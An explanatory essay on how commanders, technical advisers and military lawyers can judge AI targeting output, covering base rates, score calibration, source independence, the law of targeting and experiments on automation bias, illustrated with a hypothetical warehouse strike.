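The Army now has a career path for the kind of specialist Work wanted. It created 49B, a field for AI and machine-learning officers, on 31 October 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2025), and has considered opening it to warrant officers, the military's technical experts. The Army's aims for these officers include faster decisions and sharper targeting (Army Times, *Army stands up AI machine learning career field for officers*, 2025). They receive graduate-level training and practical experience in "building, deploying and maintaining" AI systems, according to AUSA's *Army Creates New AI, Machine Learning Career Path*.

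That description covers building the tools and keeping them running. Officers with this training could also learn to judge the tools' output for a commander, but whether they do will depend on where the Army posts them and what commanders ask of them.

Two other new roles are further from that job. Slayton (2026), in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*, reports that the first ten of the Army's new robotics technicians have graduated. Their training includes some machine learning, according to Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025), but their role is to bring robots and autonomous systems to tactical units. The Army has also commissioned technology executives into a unit called Detachment 201, adding three in June 2026. Sampson (2026), in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into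 innovation unit*, describes its purpose as bridging the gap between the military and the commercial sector. The unit could improve what the Army buys, but it does not give a commander anyone to ask about a particular target.

### Can a vendor's engineer give honest advice?

An engineer whose employer sells a system has a reason not to tell a general that it is unreliable. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Those claims will probably stay untested if the only person at headquarters who understands the system works for its vendor.

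Probasco defends the contractors who worked on Maven. Some companies started work before they had a contract or took part at a loss, which she regards as evidence that money was not their only motive. But companies also accept losses to win customers, and she notes that the exercises let them show an important customer what they could do. The Palantir engineers said that working directly with soldiers had made them feel more connected to the corps's mission. That connection probably made them work harder, but it could also make it difficult for them to admit that something they had built for those soldiers was failing.

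The corps had some protection against this bias. It sometimes gave several vendors the same task, and the programme hired a separate company, MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously. During operations, a commander could likewise keep the vendor's engineer on call to explain how the system works, but take advice on whether to trust its output from someone who had neither built nor sold it. Making that adviser a government employee would not be enough, because a government data scientist may be just as reluctant to criticise an app they wrote the day before.

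### Do civilian engineers lose their legal protection?

Civilian engineers lose their protection from attack if they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of an operation that does. Its purpose must be to support one side against the other. The guidance is not binding, and the United States interprets direct participation more broadly.

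Designing software in an office far from the war would not normally meet these conditions, but analysing intelligence for a specific attack probably would. A civilian engineer who fixes the map display may therefore keep their protection, while one who advises the commander ten minutes before the strike that the machine is right about the warehouse may lose it for as long as they take part. Giving such advice is the job commanders most need done, and it carries the greatest legal risk for civilians.

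Moving engineers to another continent reduces the physical danger, but their legal protection from attack still depends on what they do. Even engineers who keep that protection are in danger at a headquarters, because the enemy may lawfully attack the building. Contractors authorised to accompany the armed forces are entitled to prisoner-of-war status if captured, but unlike soldiers, they can be prosecuted for taking part in the fighting.

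The simplest solution is to give the job to a member of the armed forces. A 49B officer is a combatant, so they have no civilian protection to lose by advising on an attack. Commissioning a technology executive also makes them a combatant, but it does not remove any financial interest they have in a supplier.

### Are there enough specialists?

The Pentagon has had trouble staffing one small office for this kind of work. By February 2026 its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised positions, according to the GAO, Congress's watchdog. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. CSET recommends that every unit have a Responsible AI officer who reports problems, which would also require Pentagon staff to read the reports.

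The specialists also have more systems to assess. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation workforce or legal capacity to match. Its strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to learn how each one fails.

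But part of the shortage may come from how the Pentagon uses the people it has. Transportation Command, for example, found its specialists in another building. An older CSET study, *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, found that the department employed more AI talent than commonly assumed but was poor at identifying and using it. Work similarly complained in 2021 that recruits waited months for jobs and security clearances, often ended up in posts where they did not use their skills, and then left for industry.

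The Pentagon is also recruiting software engineers through its "War Force" campaign, part of a plan to automate and improve government technology (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*). The recruits will be young and will serve for two years (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). Two years is long enough to build useful software, but short for someone who must also learn how targeting works and persuade a general to listen.

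Having an adviser at every level of command, which Work's comparison with military lawyers implies, therefore looks unrealistic for now. It would be much easier to find a few advisers for the headquarters where commanders approve target lists, and they would advise on more decisions there than in any single unit.

### Would it be better to train commanders?

Unlike advisers, training can reach everyone who uses the system. A pilot or an artillery crew may have no data scientist nearby when deciding whether to trust a detection. Commanders also need some technical knowledge to tell a competent technical adviser from a merely confident one. A commander who understands the system is less likely to treat an adviser's approval as permission, as some commanders have done with lawyers' approval. Work thought commanders should be familiar with AI without having to be experts, and he did not want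 to overload military education with more required courses.

But training goes out of date. The 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day development cycles, so a general who took a course in spring could be using a noticeably different system by autumn. A course can teach commanders that models often fail in conditions unlike those in their training data, but someone still has to check the current version's test results and recent errors to find out whether tonight's conditions differ in that way. A commander in the middle of a campaign is unlikely to have time to do this.

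## What should advisers ask about an AI-enabled plan?

Before a commander acts on an AI-enabled plan, a technical adviser can establish how often the system is right in similar conditions. A legal adviser can then judge whether that record, together with the other evidence, is enough to treat the target as lawful. A hypothetical case with invented figures shows what each would need to ask.

The warehouse on the edge of the town is now under snow. At 9 p.m. it appears on an analyst's screen inside a yellow box, labeled "ammunition storage" with a score of 0.91. A language model has written a summary that cites last Tuesday's drone image, an intercepted phone call and an informant. Below the summary, the software ranks three ways to strike, with an aircraft twelve minutes away listed first. The analyst nominates the target, and the file goes to the commander, who calls in both advisers.

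### Do the test results apply here?

The technical adviser should start with the test report for the software version now running. The report should show what the testers asked the system to do, which places the test images showed, and in what season they were taken.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, advise commanders to check how clearly a system's developers have defined its job, since a narrow job is easier to test. One of their examples is a tool that works out which ground a sniper could see from a given spot. Companies have advertised assistants built on language models for tasks ranging from identifying enemy units to sending commands to a drone, and users are likely to use them for tasks that nobody has tested. The warehouse file contains both kinds of output. The yellow box comes from a vision model and the summary from a language model,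 so a good test result for one is not evidence that the other is reliable.

A system's purpose can also change after testing. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that a change like this calls for a new legal review. It also calls for new tests, because a model that wrongly flags many buildings may still help analysts decide where to look but be far too unreliable to nominate targets.

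Even when the task is the same, a system may perform much worse in different conditions, as Maven's early record shows. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and only 30 per cent of the time in snow. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, recounts similar drops. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

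Those figures describe old models. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that in Ukraine, engineers gathered new satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, states in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models now "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. But neither CSIS nor NGA gives an error rate, let alone separate rates for snow, jungle and crowded towns. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that NGA had announced a pilot scheme that year to accredit vision models under a standard evaluation framework. Such a scheme would be most useful to advisers if it gave them results broken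 down by terrain and weather.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that Maven's first algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate after a week of combat trials. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of the detections were wrong in the early deployment. Both could be true, because an algorithm can correctly identify most of the vehicles it is shown and still produce many false detections if most of what the camera sees is not a vehicle.

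### How many of the flagged buildings are real targets?

Suppose the test report for the warehouse model shows that it flags 90 per cent of real ammunition depots and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other buildings. The district has 1,000 large buildings, and the intelligence staff think 20 of them are depots.

The model will flag 18 of the 20 depots and 49 (5 per cent) of the other 980 buildings. An analyst therefore sees 67 yellow boxes, of which 18 (about 27 per cent) are right. If 200 of the 1,000 buildings were depots, the same model would flag 180 of them and only 40 other buildings, and about 82 per cent of the boxes would be right.

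| Real depots among 1,000 buildings | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

The general formula is the number of correct flags divided by all flags:

share right = (detection rate × targets) ÷ (detection rate × targets + false-flag rate × non-targets)

The base rate is the proportion of real targets among all the objects examined. It depends on the district, so the model's developers cannot put it in the test report. The intelligence staff have to estimate it, perhaps from how many guns the enemy has and how many shells those guns fire. The technical adviser has to get that estimate and use it to calculate the chance that a flagged warehouse is a depot. Otherwise the commander will hear "90 per cent" and probably take that for the chance. Test results can also mislead, as the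 last row of the table shows. If half of the pictures in a test show depots, the testers can truthfully report that 95 per cent of the flags were right, but that figure would be badly wrong for this district.

The estimate of 20 depots is uncertain. If the staff can say only that there are between 10 and 40, the share of correct flags lies between about 15 and 43 per cent, and the adviser should give the commander that range. Snow could lower the share further. If it cut the detection rate to 30 per cent and left the false flags unchanged, only six of 55 flags would be correct, and the system would miss 14 of the 20 depots.

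Planners already use this reasoning, though not always with numbers. American officers expect to tolerate more errors from algorithms in a naval war in the Pacific than on land, especially in a city, according to Bateman and Manson. The argument is that once merchant ships have had time to leave an area, almost everything still there is hostile. The base rate would then be much higher, even though the algorithm would be no better. This reasoning is sound only if the civilians have left, and a few dozen fishing boats could invalidate it. Civilian testers sometimes build an assumed base rate into the test. For example, a test by the US standards institute NIST (2026) of software that looks for emergencies in images assumes a 1 per cent chance that an emergency is taking place, and assigns separate weights to misses and false alarms.

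### What does a score of 0.91 mean?

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. About 91 per cent of the buildings that score about 0.91 should turn out to be depots. The adviser can test this by sorting old detections by score and comparing them with what troops found or later images showed. If nobody has made that comparison, 0.91 shows at most that the model ranks this building above one with 0.80.

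Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose the developers calibrated the score on a set of pictures, half of which showed depots. In that set, a score of 0.91 means odds of about ten to one that the building is a depot. In the district, the odds before anyone looks at the picture are one to 49, rather than even as in the calibration set. Multiplying ten to one by one to 49 gives odds of about one to five, or a probability of roughly 17 per cent. This is below the 27 per cent for all flagged buildings because that average includes buildings with higher scores.

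The adviser should also find out who chose the score at which a yellow box appears. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, describes a hypothetical system that looks for several features of an enemy fighter. If it flags only people who show every feature, 99 per cent of those it flags are fighters, but it misses half of all fighters. If it also flags people who show 90 per cent of the features, it catches more fighters but wrongly flags more civilians. Wolf concludes that the commander has to weigh these two kinds of error. A threshold that an engineer set for an intelligence task, in which a false alarm takes up a minute of an analyst's time, does not replace the commander's judgement.

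### How old is the evidence, and what is missing?

The adviser should tell the commander the date on which each piece of evidence was recorded and how quickly that kind of evidence goes out of date. A map display that refreshed a second ago may show a drone image that is several days old. A year-old image can still show where a warehouse is, but a six-day-old image may be useless for showing what is inside, since a few trucks could empty the building overnight. Just Security notes that warnings about outdated intelligence reportedly went unheeded before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

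Advisers should ask whether the three sources in the summary are independent. If the informant heard about the shells from a man on the intercepted call, the call and the informant are one source. Suppose instead that the informant knows nothing of the other evidence and is as reliable as the vision model, so that he would confirm 90 per cent of real depots and 5 per cent of other buildings. If the staff asked him about all 67 flagged buildings, he would confirm about 16 of the 18 depots and only two or three of the other 49 buildings. About 87 per cent of the buildings he confirmed would then be depots. If he is repeating rumours already reflected in the software's output, the figure stays at 27 per cent.

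A language model can hide the fact that two reports describe the same event by summarizing them in separate sentences. It may also invent a source. The adviser, or an analyst the adviser trusts, should therefore open the original image, transcript and report instead of relying on the summary.

The ranked list of strikes shows the commander only the options that the software kept. Maven's published criteria for comparing aircraft, such as distance and fuel, do not account for the people living behind the warehouse. The adviser should ask which options the software removed and why. The adviser should also ask whether it can propose watching the building for another night, because software that can only rank strikes will never list waiting as an option, even when waiting is sensible.

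The plan also predicts that the enemy's guns will stop firing without these shells. Probasco and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for predictions unless they rest on well-understood physics and directly relevant data, as a forecast of where a missile will land does. They cite research that found few other models of combat had ever been adequately validated. More data would not remove all the doubt either, just as someone who is nearly certain after a million tosses that a coin is fair still does not know how the next toss will land.

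### What should the lawyer ask?

The legal adviser now knows that the yellow box alone is right about one time in four, and that the other evidence might not be independent. The adviser has to judge whether all of this supports the conclusion that the warehouse is a military objective. Under Additional Protocol I, an object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

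The vision model relied on shapes and marks that tend to go with ammunition depots, such as fences and heavy truck tracks. Wolf calls such signs proxy features and contrasts them with the features that make a target lawful. An enemy soldier's uniform is a proxy. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces, and a uniform is usually good evidence of that. Other proxies are much weaker. The Israeli system Lavender reportedly took account of whether a person often changed phones or shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, which many civilians might also do.

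A high confidence score for a proxy does not settle whether a target is lawful. Even if a system is 95 per cent confident that a person is wearing a uniform, and the score is perfectly calibrated, that person may be a medic, or may be wounded or surrendering, and the law protects people in all three situations. Similarly, a warehouse that certainly held shells last Tuesday may not be a military objective tonight.

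The lawyer should also check that the coordinates match the building in the file, because a strike can hit the wrong building even when the legal case for attacking the intended one is sound. In 1999 NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building. Wolf uses the case to argue that the duty to verify covers every stage, from deciding which kinds of object are lawful targets to locating the particular target.

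Some doubt will remain. The law requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, but it sets no percentage at which doubt becomes acceptable. On Wolf's reading, a further check is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as delay or danger to troops. Measuring the error rate is therefore itself a precaution, because without it nobody can estimate what another check would achieve. Halving the errors of a system that is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 would spare far more civilians than halving those of a system that is wrong in one, so a delay that is justified for the first system might not be justified for the second.

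The warehouse cannot move, so waiting for another drone flight at dawn would delay the strike by only a night. If the enemy has no attack planned before then, the flight seems feasible. If the enemy's guns are due to open fire at four in the morning, the lawyer might accept less certainty.

A useful check brings in evidence that the system did not have. According to Wolf, a human reviewer is unlikely to be able to retrace all of a complex system's steps in the time available, and will more realistically judge whether the result seems right. A new kind of evidence can catch errors that this judgment would miss, but only if it distinguishes targets from civilians. According to +972's disputed report on Lavender, operators checked only whether the person the system flagged was male. If that is right, the check would have passed any man the system had wrongly flagged.

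The lawyer should then ask what harm to civilians the plan leaves out. Assaad and Dorsey write that developers rarely give these systems safeguards for estimating collateral damage or assessing proportionality, and they doubt that doing so is technically possible. If the system detects nobody near the warehouse, the area may be empty, but the model may also be unable to detect people indoors, or nobody may have told the staff about the families who moved into the loading bay when the snow came. The lawyer can insist that someone look for civilians there. The commander must still judge whether the expected harm would be excessive.

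### Where should one adviser hand over to the other?

The technical adviser should tell the lawyer any fact that changes the probability of hitting civilians or the value of doing another check, but can leave out details such as the number of layers in the neural network. Relevant facts include the share of the model's flags in the district that are wrong, the age of the image, a common origin for two sources, and the model's inability to detect people under a roof.

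They also have to agree on what their terms mean. "False-positive rate" usually refers to the share of harmless objects that a system flags, which is 5 per cent in the warehouse example. A lawyer could easily take it to mean the share of flags that are wrong, which is 73 per cent. Even Wolf, who is careful on the subject, defines the term in the first sense and later uses it in the second. The safest way to brief the figure is to say that of every 67 buildings the system flags here, about 18 are depots.

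Neither adviser should answer the other's question. A technical adviser who tells the commander that 87 per cent is "good enough to strike" is giving a legal opinion without considering the people in the loading bay. A lawyer who says that the latest update has fixed the problem with snow is guessing, unless they have seen the tests. Both also depend on the intelligence staff for the number of depots and on the operations staff for the value of the strike. The ICRC points out that the people who use a system, rather than the system itself, must comply with the law.

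The advisers may still disagree. The technical adviser might suspect that the informant and the intercepted call share an origin, while the intelligence officer who runs the informant is sure they do not. The lawyer might think the remaining evidence is sufficient either way. Combining these views into a single rating, such as "medium confidence", would hide the disagreement about the sources, which is the one thing the commander can act on. The commander should hear each view from the person who holds it, and should also hear what fact would settle the question and how long it would take to get.

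For the warehouse, the technical adviser could say that the flag alone is right about one time in four, that the informant's report would raise that probability a great deal if he is independent, and that nobody has confirmed that he is. The intelligence officer could explain why the informant is credible. The lawyer could then advise that the law requires the staff to wait until a drone can observe the warehouse at dawn, since nothing requires a strike before then. The staff should record the disagreement in the target file so that the dawn shift knows what to look for with the drone.

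### Does an opaque model defeat these questions?

An adviser could ask all the questions so far and still not know why the model put a box around this building. Critics of opaque models regard this gap as fatal. Assaad and Dorsey argue that models whose reasoning nobody can examine are poorly suited to military decisions. An adviser who cannot see the reasoning may not notice that the model has mistaken a snowplough's tracks for an ammunition truck's.

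People often rely on things they cannot fully explain. A handler does not know exactly what a sniffer dog smells, but can hide explosives in some of 100 cars and count how many the dog finds and how many empty cars it stops at. Testers can measure a vision model's errors in the same way. The adviser can judge the model's error rate, the age of its data and the independence of other sources without knowing how it works internally. Testers can also compare the model with people, whose reasoning is not always clear either. A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in 2026 would require proof that AI-enabled systems for using force make no more errors than trained human operators, according to Just Security.

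Past performance is most useful for judging a model that recognises objects, because there are many past cases and someone can check each against the facts. It is a poor guide for plans and predictions. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a study from the US Army War College Press, explains that even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good. The best available plan may have failed, and a plan that succeeded may have relied on a coincidence in the data. The remaining test is whether the plan matches the staff's own experience, but this can reinforce their biases.

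Even for object recognition, a test result is an average over past cases, so it can't show that tonight's building is unlike all of them. Assaad and Dorsey are right that no set of test data can cover every battlefield. An explanation would sometimes help by showing that the model had relied on the tracks. Without one, the adviser can at least compare tonight's image with those in the test set and tell the commander if none of them shows snow.

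Opacity is therefore a serious problem for recommendations but a smaller one for detections when the system has recently been tested in similar conditions. The staff can treat an AI-generated plan like a suggestion from an untested colleague and check each factual claim separately, including the claim that the guns depend on this warehouse. If the adviser has neither relevant test results nor an explanation for the score of 0.91, the adviser should recommend leaving the score out of the decision and seeing whether the other evidence alone would justify the strike.

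## Do people keep their own judgement after a machine has advised them?

A technical adviser can warn a commander that the yellow box on the warehouse is correct about one time in four, but the warning achieves little if the commander has already made a decision based on the box. In experiments, people resist a machine's wrong advice fairly well when they can look at the evidence again, and badly when they cannot. Military participants have deferred to machines less than many legal scholars expected, but they were cadets and soldiers responding to invented scenarios.

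Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. Striking the warehouse because the software had put a box around it, despite reports that the building stores grain, would be an error of commission. Overlooking a real depot because it had no box would be an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, in that people reject a machine's advice even though the evidence shows that it is reliable.

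Anchoring is the influence of a number or answer that someone sees before making a judgement. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* gives the example of detection software that labels an essay "AI content: 87%". A teacher who sees that figure first may let it affect how they read the essay. The warehouse's score of 0.91 could affect an analyst in the same way, even one who intends to make up their own mind.

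### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

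In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to be of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates of switching were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

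Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate aversion. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, cadets would have rejected almost nine in ten of its correct answers. But the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly on their own, so the AI must often have agreed with them. The researchers counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer, so they may have counted many cadets as rejecting the AI when they had simply kept a correct answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

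The finding that cadets were better at resisting wrong advice is more solid, but the reason is unclear. West Point teaches its students about AI, and the cadets knew more about it than the public did. Yet in the combined sample, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The academy may select people who are harder to sway, or military training in general may make people harder to sway. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

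Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in training. Whether the source was a human or a machine mattered much less. This is encouraging for technical advisers, because they would bring test results to a commander, and these cadets, at least, took testing into account.

### Why did earlier experiments find more deference?

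The civilians in the West Point comparison came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that, on the same aircraft task, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. But switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often they followed wrong advice.

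*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight images in turn, each for about two-thirds of a second, with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

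In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3 per cent of such answers, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. It made little difference whether the advice came from a talking humanoid or a plain machine with a text box.

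People judging an aircraft in the easy rounds could compare the picture with a guide. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, so they could not find out that the robot was guessing. This difference probably explains much of the gap. A commander who reads a language model's summary without opening the original image is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

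*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found a more moderate effect. The team, which included a researcher from the UK's defence laboratory, asked 295 people online whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with advice, and half of the advice was wrong. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of advice and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. This made them right about 76 per cent of the time with good advice and 57 per cent with bad advice. People in an earlier study who had no advice were right 67 per cent of the time, so the gain from good advice and the loss from bad advice were almost equal. Participants who thought the advice came from a human followed it about as often as those who thought it came from AI, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference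 to any confident source.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports the most realistic test, two experiments with soldiers and a copy of a real targeting interface. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, but that this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

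Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the fear of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. The criticism is fair, and the experiment is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice. But soldiers can trust a machine less than an officer and still trust it too much. To find out whether they would stop a bad strike, researchers would have to give them wrong recommendations and count how many they approved. Soldiers may also be more careful in a study than in a war. According to disputed press reports, Israeli operators approved targets within seconds during wartime.

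These experiments also could not detect the software's influence over what people look at, because the researchers, rather than the software, chose what participants judged. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow a commander's options long before the commander knows there is a choice to make. Kahn and colleagues likewise say that they could not measure errors of omission.

### What makes people more likely to defer?

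People defer more when a task is hard and when they are unsure of themselves. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers more often in the difficult rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. In Holbrook's first experiment, people who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 per cent on average, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept that answer. Taking advice when unsure makes sense if the case is easier for the adviser, but some conditions, such as snow on a warehouse roof, may confuse both the analyst and the model.

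Haste has a similar effect, as *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports. The automation was useful in that experiment. Of the answers that participants called definite, 74 per cent were right before the advice and 87 per cent after it. But people in a hurry may rely just as heavily on a worse system. Tiredness may make this harder to notice. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of a simulated search for undersea threats, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. People on a night shift could therefore report high confidence in a target partly because they are tired.

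Experience gives some protection, but even experts make many more mistakes when the machine is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

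The kind of expertise may matter too. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* asked 57 computer science students to judge cybersecurity recommendations. They tended to disagree when the advice came from an AI. Students who knew more about security agreed with the recommendations more often, but knowledge of machine learning made no difference. The sample is small and the students were not officers, but the result is a reason to doubt that a data scientist who knows nothing about targets will judge one well.

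A machine's good record can also make people careless. The first ten suggestions the radiologists received were all correct, because the researchers wanted the system to seem credible before it began to fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As targeting software improves, it should make fewer wrong nominations, but its users may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

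### Do human advisers protect independent judgement?

An adviser beside the commander could counter the machine's influence or become someone else to defer to. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The cadets then faced an invented wartime dilemma with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers, to saving all the soldiers by sacrificing all the civilians, which would cause fewer deaths in total.

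After the cadets had chosen, their adviser recommended in writing that they keep total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About 48 per cent changed their choice, whether the adviser was human or a robot. The cadets then received the opposite advice, to protect civilians. Of the 30 who had changed their choice the first time, 28 changed it again, including all ten with a human adviser. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original choice.

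The dilemma had no correct answer, so cadets who changed their minds were not necessarily wrong, and some may have found each argument persuasive. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects a trusted human colleague to make commanders more independent, because the cadets followed the last advice they heard, and a human's advice influenced them no less than a robot's. A commander who hears only from a technical adviser might defer to that adviser instead of to the software.

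None of these experiments had a lawyer or data scientist question an AI's output in front of the person who had to decide. There is also little evidence about rank, although a captain who doubts a target may find a colonel's approval harder to resist than the software's score. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* tested 32 members of the public and varied the rank of the software agent, not of the person. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These officers are much closer than cadets to the people who approve targets, but the survey covered what made them trust AI, not whether they would follow it when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues name sergeants, mid-career officers and whole teams as subjects for future research.

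### Which remedies work?

The best-supported remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), measures that withhold the advice or require a first judgement have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion. After they saw it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students.

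Deciding before the machine gives its advice does not always help. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of psychiatric risk assessment, with 373 participants, in which three methods of making people think harder failed to reduce bias. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. A first answer probably offers more protection if people also write down their evidence, because they can then compare it with the machine's answer. However, deciding first may also anchor people to their own answer.

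In targeting, this remedy suits a reviewer better than the analyst who first sees the detection. The analyst looks at the warehouse because the software has put a box around it. The reviewer could receive the image without the box or the score and say what the building appears to be. The commander could then compare the two answers.

Asking people for reasons also seems to help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people who had to consider why the AI might be wrong over-relied on it less often than people who saw standard explanations. But participants often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Staff at a headquarters with hundreds of targets to review will be tempted to treat such a measure as a formality.

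Showing people the machine's uncertainty has worked less well. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which displaying the AI's confidence helped people trust it at the right times but did not make their decisions more accurate. One likely reason is that knowing when the AI's output is uncertain helps only people who have another way to find the answer. For the warehouse, a low confidence score is useful if it prompts another drone flight.

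*AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. In a set of five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer easier than doing the whole task unaided. A link to the original image, with its date and the truck tracks marked, gives an analyst something to check, whereas a sentence saying that the building "resembles known ammunition stores" does not. In the Israeli study, detailed information made soldiers as willing to trust the system as they were to trust a human officer, which is an improvement only if the system was reliable enough to justify that trust.

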